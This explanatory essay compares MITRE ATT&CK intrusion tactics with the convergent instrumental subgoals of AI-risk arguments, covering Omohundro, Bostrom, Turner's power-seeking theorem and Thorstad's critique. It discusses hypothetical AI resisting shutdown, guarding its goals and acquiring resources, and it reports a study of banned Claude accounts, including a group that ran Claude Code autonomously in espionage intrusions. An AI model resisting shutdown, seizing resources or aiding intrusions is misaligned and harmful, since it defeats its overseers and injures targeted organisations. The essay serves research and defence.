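# Cyber attack tactics and the instrumental subgoals of AI risk arguments: where they match and where they do not

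## What are attack tactics, and what are convergent subgoals?

In computer security, an attack tactic is an intermediate aim that an intruder pursues while breaking into a network and working inside it. Examples include stealing passwords and hiding from the network's defenders. Security analysts sort intruders' actions by tactic so that they can compare break-ins and decide which defences to build. Their best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, which MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, has published since 2015.

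In AI theory, a convergent subgoal is an intermediate aim that agents with very different purposes would all have reason to pursue. An agent here is any person or artificial system that chooses its actions to bring something about. Getting money is an everyday example, because it is useful both to someone who wants to cure a disease and to someone who wants to race yachts. Since 2008, several writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently capable AI system would seek resources, try to keep running and resist changes to its goals, almost regardless of the purpose its designers intended.

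The lists of attack tactics and convergent subgoals both consist of means to other goals, and some of their entries sound alike. Whether they describe the same behaviour depends on what each list contains and where its entries come from.

The operator is the person or body that gives an agent its task and has the right to direct or stop it. The target is the network or organisation that the mission is directed against. When an intelligence agency sends its hackers into a foreign ministry's computers, the agency is the operator and the ministry is the target. A company that hires testers to break into its own systems is both operator and target.

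### Tactics, techniques and procedures

MITRE describes intruders' behaviour at three levels. A tactic is the reason for an action, a technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and a procedure is the specific way a particular intruder carried out a technique. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), which explains the design of MITRE's catalogue, discusses an example that does no damage. Someone who has just broken into a Windows computer may run ipconfig.exe, a small built-in program that prints the computer's network settings, to find out what network it is on. Running the program is the procedure, the technique is System Network Configuration Discovery, and the tactic is Discovery. Getting the same details with a command in PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, would be a different procedure for the same technique.

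Technicians also routinely run ipconfig.exe to find out why a connection has failed, and the command looks the same whoever types it. Because this use is so common, Strom and colleagues think that logging the command may be enough and that an alarm at every use would be excessive.

A tactic is the reason for an action, so one kind of action can belong to several tactics. Strom and colleagues describe tactics as "tags" that MITRE attaches to a technique according to what an intruder can achieve with it. For example, an intruder might delete leftover tools to hide a break-in, or delete the victim's records to cause harm, which falls under Impact, the tactic for damage and disruption. An analyst who finds only the deletion has to infer the purpose from the circumstances.

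The catalogue grew out of exercises that MITRE ran on a closely monitored part of its own corporate network. Some staff imitated known intruders, others tried to detect them, and both teams needed a common vocabulary. MITRE made the first version in September 2013, for Windows only, and released it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. It has since added tactics when the existing ones didn't fit well. Collection, for example, was part of Exfiltration until MITRE decided that gathering data and carrying it out of the network happen at different times and give defenders separate chances to notice. MITRE added Impact in 2019, after a run of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks, because the older tactics mostly covered intruders who wanted to steal information.

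The current release is version 20, of 13 October 2026. Its largest part, Enterprise, deals with ordinary office networks and cloud services and has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (narrower variants of a technique), according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate lists of 12 tactics each. The Enterprise tactics are these, with definitions that follow MITRE's own:

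| Tactic | What the intruder is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning a later operation |
| Resource Development | Set up resources that will support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the target's network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Conceal actions by making them look like normal behaviour |
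| Defense Impairment | Break security tools, so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn what the target's environment looks like |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the target's environment |
| Collection | Gather data that bear on the intruder's goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems in order to control them |
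| Exfiltration | Steal data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

These are short-term aims, and few intruders would want most of them for their own sake. Strom and colleagues make this point about espionage, where intruders use Initial Access, Discovery and Credential Access to gain and widen their access so that they can collect and steal information.

### The end of Defense Evasion

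Material on ATT&CK from before the spring of 2026 includes a tactic that is missing from the table, Defense Evasion, which covered everything intruders do to avoid detection. The definition that CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, reproduced on its website included both uninstalling security software and encrypting scripts. On 28 April 2026, in version 19, MITRE replaced Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists this among the biggest changes in that release.

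Stealth and Defense Impairment differ in what they do to the defences. An intruder using Stealth leaves them intact and tries to be, in MITRE's words, "indistinguishable from benign activity", for instance by marking files as hidden or by setting up an email rule that moves incoming warnings out of a victim's inbox. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as direct interference with the defensive systems, such as switching off a firewall, killing the antivirus program or clearing the Windows event log. The distinction can be fine, since erasing the list of commands already typed on a machine is a Stealth technique, but stopping the machine from recording commands is Defense Impairment.

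Cat Self, who works on ATT&CK at MITRE, explained the decision to deprecate Defense Evasion in "New Tactics in Enterprise", a talk at MITRE's ATT&CK conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025). According to *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, notes on the talk from the security vendor D3 Security, the tactic had more than 45 techniques and had become a "dumping ground". Self also objected that a tactic is supposed to name a goal, whereas intruders evade defences throughout an attack while pursuing other goals.

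The complaint seems to apply about equally well to the old tactic and to Stealth, one of its successors, because intruders still hide throughout an intrusion while pursuing other aims. Defense Impairment is a better candidate for a goal in its own right, since disabling a logging system is a distinct job with a beginning and an end. MITRE has kept some techniques under both headings because, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), an intruder's intent is not always clear-cut. The vendor adds that the 28 April release changed only the labels, not how intruders behave.

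Stealth kept Defense Evasion's identification number, TA0005, while Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. In older reports, such as those from 2024, TA0005 may therefore refer to hiding, sabotaging defences, or both.

### Chains and the matrix

ATT&CK was not the first attempt to break intrusions into parts. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, borrowed the military term "kill chain", which in US targeting doctrine covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the effects of a strike. Their version for computer intrusions has seven phases:

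1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code into something a victim will open, such as a PDF file.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by way of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the intruder plants a backdoor.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine connects to a server from which the intruder can steer it.
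7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the intrusion was for, typically copying data.

Each phase of an intrusion depends on the ones before it, so a defender who blocks a single phase stops the whole intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same intruders within seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery, analyse the attempt and find that it relied on a previously unknown software flaw. In March the intruders get past the earlier defences with different files and a new delivery route, but the attempt fails because they have reused the flaw, which the defenders now know. By June the defenders have detection or blocking in place at every phase from weaponization to command and control. Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, and that defenders can recognise what is reused.

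Lockheed Martin trademarked the name Cyber Kill Chain, and its *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still presents the seven steps as ones that adversaries "must complete" to reach their objective.

Five of the seven phases listed above come before the intruder controls a machine, and the last has to cover nearly everything that happens afterwards, including the slow work of moving from one computer to the next. Paul Pols, a security expert at the Dutch company Fox-IT, tried to repair this weakness with the Unified Kill Chain. It began as a master's thesis entitled "Modeling Fancy Bear Attacks", according to BSidesLV's conference biography *Paul Pols*. (Fancy Bear is a nickname for a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.) Microsoft dates the model to 2017 and says it combines the Lockheed Martin model with ATT&CK in 18 stages. It is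 still a chain, which Pols describes in *The Unified Kill Chain* as an "ordered arrangement of phases" from the start of an attack to its completion.

ATT&CK does not require its tactics to occur in a fixed order. MITRE presents them as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques underneath. The columns run roughly from preparation to damage, but an intruder can skip some and return to others, and may repeat Discovery, Credential Access and Lateral Movement dozens of times in a large network. Blocking one tactic therefore does not necessarily stop an attack. For example, an intruder who can copy the wanted files within an hour does not need Persistence.

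The models also differ in their level of detail. Strom and colleagues place the kill chain among the high-level models, which are good for understanding the overall course of an attack but poor at showing which individual actions an intruder takes and how a defender could counter each one. Databases of individual software flaws are at the other extreme. They contain plenty of detail but little about why anybody would use a given flaw. Strom and colleagues put ATT&CK between the two. An analyst who uses ATT&CK and also wants a sequence has to reconstruct one from the evidence of a particular incident. That sequence, from first access to final effect, is an attack chain.

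### Final goals and instrumental goals

The other list starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and pursues an instrumental goal, or subgoal, because it helps with another goal. A yacht racer, for example, wants to race for its own sake and wants money because racing is expensive. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to go on living for its own sake, but an agent that doesn't could still want to survive until it finishes a job.

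The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used this kind of reasoning to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. Omohundro defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. The paper opens with a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. None of this requires malice or any goal besides winning at chess.

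Omohundro describes six drives in systems that pursue goals. Such a system will try to improve itself, because a better version would achieve more. It will try to act rationally, which for Omohundro means weighing outcomes by a consistent measure of value called a utility function, as the agent of economic theory does. It will protect that function from change. It will guard against counterfeit utility, in which the system tampers with its own measure of success and stops achieving anything. It will protect itself from harm, and it will acquire resources and use them efficiently.

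In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) built on this work and gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five such goals.

The first convergent subgoal is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists and can act. Most such agents therefore have a reason to survive even if they do not value survival in itself.

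Goal-content protection, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is the subgoal of keeping one's present final goals from changing. If those goals change, the agent will stop working toward them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist rewires it to enjoy burning them, so that it would destroy the books it had been collecting. Bostrom regards this subgoal as in a sense more basic than survival, because an agent could accept its own end if a successor with the same goals carried on. It applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. An agent might change its final goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or because it has a final goal about what sort of goals to have, as when a person wants to become more compassionate.

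Cognitive enhancement means reasoning better and knowing more. It is a convergent subgoal because better decisions tend to help with any goal. It isn't always worthwhile, though, since thinking and learning take time and resources, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own.

Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean the search for more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. A software agent might want faster algorithms so that it could do more thinking on the same hardware, and an agent that has to build things might want better engineering.

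Resource acquisition is the subgoal of gaining money, computing power, access or other general-purpose means. Bostrom doubts that an agent with a modest goal would stop once it had enough, because even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use additional resources for backup systems or for defences around that region.

The strength of the general argument and the assumptions it needs are a separate question from what is on the list. As Bostrom states it, the claim has two limits. It describes tendencies across many agents and situations, so a single agent that shows no interest in resources does not refute it. It also covers only what agents will seek, not how they will do so, since a very capable agent might find methods no human has thought of.

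The two lists rest on different kinds of evidence. MITRE (2026) describes its catalogue as "grounded in real-world observations", and for the most part this is right. Strom and colleagues say they draw largely on public reports of incidents, mostly ones that analysts suspect to be the work of persistent, well-organised groups. They also include some techniques that security researchers have published but no known intruder has used yet. The record has gaps because some intrusions are never detected, victims never make most incidents public, and MITRE does not accept leaked or classified material as a basis for its entries on particular groups.

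Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 had no incidents to catalogue, and no AI system at the time was capable enough to test their claims. They made their lists by asking what a capable agent with almost any goal would have reason to do. An analyst who misreads a break-in can introduce an error into ATT&CK, but a convergent subgoal can be wrong for a more basic reason, because the systems people actually build may not weigh means against ends as the argument assumes.

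## Why do intruders with different aims take the same steps?

Suppose a spy, an extortionist and a saboteur each break into the same hospital's network. The spy wants a politician's medical records, the extortionist wants to encrypt the patient files and sell the hospital the key, and the saboteur wants the wards to stop working. All three need a way in. The first account they steal will probably give them little access, so they will look for one with more rights. They also need to keep the hospital's technicians from noticing them until the job is done. Their steps differ only near the end, when the spy copies files and the other two do damage.

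This overlap is the best reason for comparing ATT&CK's tactics with Bostrom's subgoals. Administrator rights are useful for many kinds of crime, just as money is useful for many goals in life. Someone who had never seen a break-in could probably guess half the matrix by asking what anyone would have to do to get something out of another organisation's computers.

The public record of state hacking fits this picture fairly well. Hagen (2026), in *The APT Paradox*, examined 60 campaigns from January 2024 to July 2025 and linked 57 to Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. North Korean groups stole cryptocurrency as well as defence secrets, Russian groups concentrated on diplomats and Ukraine, and Chinese groups favoured government and telecommunications networks. Yet 24 campaigns began by deceiving a person, for instance by email, and only 5 began by exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker.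 The sample contains only publicly reported campaigns, and gaining entry is only the first step of an intrusion.

APT41, a group that analysts believe the Chinese state sponsors, runs both espionage and money-making campaigns, according to *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025). In June 2026 analysts at the security company NCC Group described how MuddyWater, a group that they connect with Iran's intelligence ministry, had posed as the Chaos ransomware gang to hide its spying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Cyber Espionage*. Such a disguise can work only if intrusions for spying and for extortion look much the same most of the way through. Google also points out that a hostile state can exploit data that criminals have posted on a leak site just as it would exploit data from its own spies.

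### A network with ten data stores

A step that is useful for many goals need not be useful for a particular one. For example, an intruder might want the contents of exactly one of a network's ten data stores. The intruder's ordinary account opens two stores. An administrator account opens those two and seven others, and neither account opens the tenth. The intruder can try to become administrator, but the defenders catch 30% of such attempts, and getting caught ends the mission.

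| Where the wanted data are | Number of stores | Success if the intruder stays put | Success if the intruder escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the ordinary account | 2 | 100% | 70% |
| Open only to the administrator | 7 | 0% | 70% |
| Closed to both accounts | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown, each store equally likely | 10 | 20% | 63% |

An intruder who has no idea where the data are is more likely to succeed by escalating. Escalating works 63% of the time (a 70% chance of getting past the defenders times a 90% chance that the administrator account opens the right store), compared with 20% for staying put. The defenders would have to catch about 78% of escalation attempts to make the two options equally likely to succeed.

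An intruder who knows that the data are in one of the two open stores should stay put, because that always works. The seven extra stores are worth nothing to this intruder, so any risk of detection, however small, is a reason not to try to reach them.

Escalating privileges helps for seven of the ten possible targets, hurts for two and makes no difference for one. If ten sensible intruders each wanted a different store and knew which one, an observer would see seven of them try to become administrator and might report that intruders tend to seek higher privileges. That would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to the intruder who came for an open store, because convergence is a claim about most goals and each intruder is pursuing only one.

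The example gives two separate reasons to expect escalation, and they can conflict. An intruder who doesn't know where to look cares about the average chance of success, whereas an observer of many intruders counts how many of them would gain by escalating. Suppose the defenders caught 90% of attempts to escalate. Escalating would then succeed only 9% of the time on average, against 20% for staying put, so the uncertain intruder should stay put. But seven of the ten informed intruders would still escalate, because staying put gives them no chance of reaching their stores and escalating gives them a 10% chance.

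### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021) makes this kind of reasoning exact. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total discounted reward on average.

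Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the value that an agent could achieve from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onward. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

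Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state that it can never leave has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the ten-store network, if the agent values exactly one store and each store is equally likely to be that one, the ordinary account has power 0.2 and the administrator account 0.9. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the 63% for an attempt at escalation is the attempt's expected power.

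The theorem compares two actions, and it has two main conditions:

1. The futures open to the agent after one action must contain a copy of the futures open after the other. This means that somebody could relabel the states, by swapping them in pairs, so that everything possible after the smaller action is also possible after the larger one.
2. The agent must be able to reach those futures only by taking one of the two actions.

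For any reward function, we can count the ways of reassigning its rewards to the states that make each action optimal. If both conditions hold, the count for the larger action is at least as high as the count for the smaller one. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which the larger action at least ties.

The proof pairs reward functions. In an example with two rooms, the right room contains a copy of the left room and one more option. If a reward function makes the left room best, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes the right room best. Every reward function that favors the left room therefore has a partner that favors the right, and the extra option can add reward functions that favor the right and have no partner.

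A second theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over the very long run. For most reassignments of reward, such agents end up in the larger set of permanent end-states. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that keeps running has many possible end-states, so avoiding shutdown is best for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. Walking into the nearest ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while going elsewhere leaves thousands of other endings reachable, so survival is best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

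These results hold for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues stress that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

The ten-store network does not meet the first condition. An intruder who stays put is certain to get into a store, while one who escalates has at best a 70% chance, and no relabelling can turn a certainty into a 70% chance. If the defenders never caught anybody, the theorem would apply but would be unnecessary, because nine stores that include the original two are obviously no worse than two. The theorem therefore leaves out the risk of being caught, which a real intruder has to weigh before escalating.

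The option that gives less power can also be the best one for most goals. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with power 2/3, yet northeast is best for two-thirds of reward functions. Another appendix covers agents of limited ability. An optimal agent could find a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the best policy the agent knows. On that definition, an administrator account gives little power to an intruder who doesn't know how to use it.

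### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chances of achieving many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, in the ten-store network, the percentages are the same for a thief and for a security tester whose contract rules out administrator accounts, but the tester stops at the ordinary account. Arguments about AI risk need the even stronger claim that agents would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity.

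Thorstad also asks why it matters that an action is best for "most" reward functions. It doesn't matter to the agent, which acts on its own goal and already accounts for any uncertainty about that goal. The count could matter to an outsider who doesn't know the goal, but an outsider who relies on it treats every reassignment of rewards as equally likely, as if nobody had chosen the goal. Thorstad calls this assumption designer neutrality.

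In an intrusion, the outsider is the defender. A defender who guards the ten stores and cannot tell which intruder has arrived has good reason to watch the administrator accounts. But real intruders do not choose among the stores at random. Organisations usually keep the data that spies want behind tighter permissions, so the share of missions that require escalation is probably higher than seven in ten. For an AI agent at work in an office, the share is probably lower than seven in ten, since whoever assigns it a task will normally give it an account that opens the right store.

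Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not reward bad kinds of power-seeking. That may well be true, but the theorem does not support this claim about how hard design is.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Within Dreamland the agent can move from any state to any other, but it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders of the theorem might answer that a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but then they would no longer be predicting behaviour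 by counting states. If they instead accept the result, it follows that designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland.

The example of the ten stores has the same weakness. If we divide one of the two open stores into twenty folders and count each folder as a possible target, there are 29 targets, and the ordinary account opens 21 of them. Escalating now helps for 7, hurts for 21 and makes no difference for 1. Even an intruder with no idea where to look does better without escalating, with a 72% chance of success against 68%. Only the description of the network has changed. The claim that a step is useful for most goals therefore depends on a list of goals, and that list has to be justified.

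Two further objections concern the kind of agent in the model. Thorstad finds it odd to assume that a machine is intelligent enough to overpower humanity and then to model its thinking with a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which rewards attach directly to states. Thorstad also notes that we can tell little about what an agent with morals will do by counting its options. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her, but nobody concludes that she is probably in danger because three of these options are bad.

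In a later paper, Turner and the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli conjecture that the results extend to trained systems. They suggest that different reward settings would instil different internal goals, and that most settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what anyone has proved and needs its own argument. So far, the theorem supports only the claim that keeping options open is best under most ways of assigning rewards to a fixed set of states. Researchers who study intruders can count what real groups have done instead of counting hypothetical goals.

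### How often do real intruders share tactics?

The obvious test would be to sort ATT&CK's groups by motive and compare how often each kind uses each tactic. *Threat Actor Type Inference and Characterization within Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021) points out that ATT&CK mentions a group's motives only in the free text of its description, so researchers cannot simply filter by them.

Comparisons that do not sort groups by motive find many shared techniques. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) examined the 152 groups in a 2024 version of ATT&CK and found that only 52, about a third, had any technique that no other group used. About half of the groups had tricked somebody into opening a malicious file. These profiles are incomplete, since almost half of the catalogue's techniques are not linked to any group, so some techniques that now look unique may be shared.

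*To Change Or To Stick* (2024) examines which techniques tend to occur together in the records of five groups, two of which, Electrum and Covellite, are known for their interest in electricity networks. It found that 75% of the pairings appeared in only one group's records, and that the most widely shared pairings involved hiding and exploring the victim's network. Intruders seem to have more needs in common than methods. This fits Bostrom's thesis, which predicts what agents will seek but not how they will get it.

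González-Manzano, de Fuentes and colleagues (2023), in *A technical characterization of APTs by leveraging public resources*, come closest to a comparison by motive. They ran 4,686 pieces of malware from state-linked groups, and 11,651 pieces of ransomware and trojans (malware that poses as something harmless), through public analysis tools that list the ATT&CK techniques in each sample. Techniques from the same tactics turned up in both sets, but at different rates, as these shares calculated from their sample counts show:

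| Tactic | State-linked malware | Ransomware and trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 91% | 83% |
| Defense Evasion | 56% | 49% |
| Persistence | 56% | 40% |
| Privilege Escalation | 49% | 14% |
| Exfiltration | 22% | 2% |
| Lateral Movement | 10% | 4% |
| Impact | 2% | 7% |

Looking around and hiding are common in both sets, and the larger gaps are in other tactics. The differences were consistent enough for a machine learning program to tell the two sets apart in most cases. However, most of the criminal samples were ransomware, which exists to encrypt files, so the 7% figure for Impact suggests that the automated analysis missed a lot. Two techniques stand out in the Privilege Escalation gap. Intercepting calls to Windows functions was 36 percentage points more common in the state-linked samples, and injecting code into another running program was 19 points more common. At the time, ATT&CK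 listed the first technique under three tactics, so it also counts towards the Persistence row. State-linked groups also have more money and skill than most criminals, and some of them steal for profit, so the table does not isolate the effect of motive.

The figure for Privilege Escalation also varies a great deal from study to study. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, counted tactics across 115 groups and 484 malware families and put Defense Evasion at 85%, Persistence at 53%, Lateral Movement at 16% and Privilege Escalation at only 5%. They suggest that intruders may get higher rights by stealing passwords, or that defenders often miss the attempt. Their way of counting probably also lowers the figure, because they file the technique of making a program start with the computer under Persistence alone, although ATT&CK also lists it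 under Privilege Escalation. Concealment is common on every count, but the evidence that most intruders escalate is much weaker than the ten-store example might suggest.

### What 832 banned users asked Claude to do

AI companies see a different side of intruders' work, because they can see what people ask their models to help with. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail, summarized what each user did, and matched the techniques in the summaries to version 18 of ATT&CK, the last with Defense Evasion as a single tactic. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics of that version.

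Defense Evasion was the largest category, and 84.4% of users sought help with it. About 69% wanted help building attack tools, mostly malware; 64.7% wanted help disguising files or code; and 55.9% wanted help collecting data from a compromised machine. Only 54 users, or 6.5%, used Claude for Lateral Movement. Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Impact together made up 8.7% of all observations.

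These numbers cover only what users asked Claude for, so an intruder who moves from machine to machine with stolen passwords, without asking Claude about it, does not appear under Lateral Movement. The close match between 84.4% here and Rahman and Williams' 85% for Defense Evasion is probably a coincidence, since this study counts users and theirs counts groups and malware. Guru and colleagues do not sort the accounts by motive, but they report that the most and least dangerous users sought help with Defense Evasion and Resource Development about equally often, which fits the idea that nearly everybody needs tools and ways to hide.

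Guru and colleagues scored how dangerous each user was from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The average score was 46.8, but users who asked for help with Lateral Movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted the score as well. Technical skill and the number of techniques were weak predictors, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues allow that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users, including some with little skill, asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

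One case, GTG-1002, reached the maximum of 100. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company made public in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary open-source hacking tools, so that the model ran the commands itself and decided what to do next. The campaign's ATT&CK profile was unremarkable, with 30 techniques under 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk users had similar profiles, and several low-risk users had more techniques.

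Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK lacks entries for what made GTG-1002 dangerous. Each of the 13,873 observations fitted an existing entry, but no entry covers an AI agent that links the stages of an attack on its own, changes direction in real time or acts without human involvement. They propose new categories that cut across the tactics, and Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE. For now, an analyst can use ATT&CK to record an attempt to gain administrator access, but not whether a person or a model decided that the attempt was worth the risk.

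## Which tactics amount to resource acquisition?

Administrator access looks like the kind of general-purpose means that Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to acquire, whether a person or a model seeks it. The tactics Resource Development, Initial Access, Credential Access and Lateral Movement also give an intruder something new, as does Resource Hijacking, the technique of using a victim's computers for one's own ends. How well each matches the subgoal of resource acquisition depends on why an agent would want more than it already has.

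### Why an agent would want more

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that the chess robot would want resources such as computing power to search for moves and money to buy chess books and tutors. Since it values only winning at chess, it would accept breaking into computers and robbing banks as ways to get them. It should also acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them first.

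*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument for resource acquisition to one conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, the robot should try to get more resources. The conclusion depends on resources helping. They do for most goals, but Omohundro allows for "perverse" ones, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

Bostrom expects a machine to keep acquiring resources even if it has no one to impress and so lacks the desire for status that partly drives people to accumulate far more than they need. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, so it would always have some use for more. Getting more would also take few resources. An agent that could build a self-copying spacecraft would need to launch only one, and the copies would keep gathering resources.

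Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking unless it had something better to do. Impatience would not stop it, because an agent that cares less about distant gains also cares less about distant costs.

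All this rests on the assumption that the agent can acquire resources easily. Bostrom accepts that acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that can't acquire resources easily, or for agents competing with others of similar power. Both conditions usually apply to an intruder in somebody else's network.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Suppose it does not care what happens in one region. Every best plan will still take resources from that region if three things hold:

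1. The agent can spare whatever the taking costs at the start, and gets it back.
2. The resources it takes are enough to carry out some plan elsewhere.
3. That plan achieves more than anything the agent could do without them.

The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. In a toy version, each region is a string of binary digits, and the agent can destroy a digit for energy or use energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, it destroys all or all but one of the digits in the region it doesn't care about.

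Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources "are never detrimental" because they only add to what an agent can do. In a break-in, however, stealing a second password may set off an alarm that causes the intruder to lose the first. Their model excludes such a loss because nothing in it happens by chance, and an action in one region cannot take away resources that the agent is holding or using elsewhere.

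### How the tactics compare

The grades below rest on what the intruder gains, whether it would serve almost any other goal, and whether it lasts beyond the mission.

| Tactic or technique | Gain | Serves almost any other goal? | Lasts beyond the mission? | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | Servers, domains, accounts, tools | Mostly | Often | Close |
| Initial Access | A way into one network | Only if the intruder can sell it | Until the owner closes it | Partial |
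| Credential Access | Passwords, keys, login tokens | Inside the network, sometimes outside | Until they expire or the owner changes them | Partial |
| Privilege Escalation | Higher permissions | Yes, inside the network | Until the owner revokes them | Close |
| Lateral Movement | Control of further machines | Seldom | Seldom | Weak |
| Resource Hijacking | Computing power, bandwidth | Yes, once turned into money | The earnings do | Close |

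Resource Development mostly happens outside the target's network. MITRE lists ways to buy, rent, build or steal servers, domain names, email accounts, malware and access to AI models, among other things. A rented server can run a chess program as easily as a fake login page, and the target cannot take it back. Other purchases, such as a domain name that imitates a particular bank's, are useful for only one job.

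Intruders also treat much of this infrastructure as disposable. MITRE notes that renting virtual servers lets them set up, change and shut down their equipment quickly, and makes it harder to trace. An agent following Bostrom's argument would presumably keep anything that was easy to keep. The MITRE entry closest to that argument covers home and small-office routers, which intruders sometimes take over to attack somebody else, with no interest in the networks behind them. They use the owner's router much as Benson-Tilsen and Soares' agent would use resources from a region it is indifferent to.

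Initial Access gives an intruder a way into one organisation, often through an account with few rights. That access has little direct use to someone with no interest in the organisation, but it can be sold. MITRE's Resource Development tactic includes buying access from brokers who have already broken in. A broker can sell a foothold in a hospital to a spy or an extortionist and use the money for any goal. Initial Access only partly matches resource acquisition because the foothold itself is useful only in that hospital, which can cut off access by fixing the weakness the intruder used.

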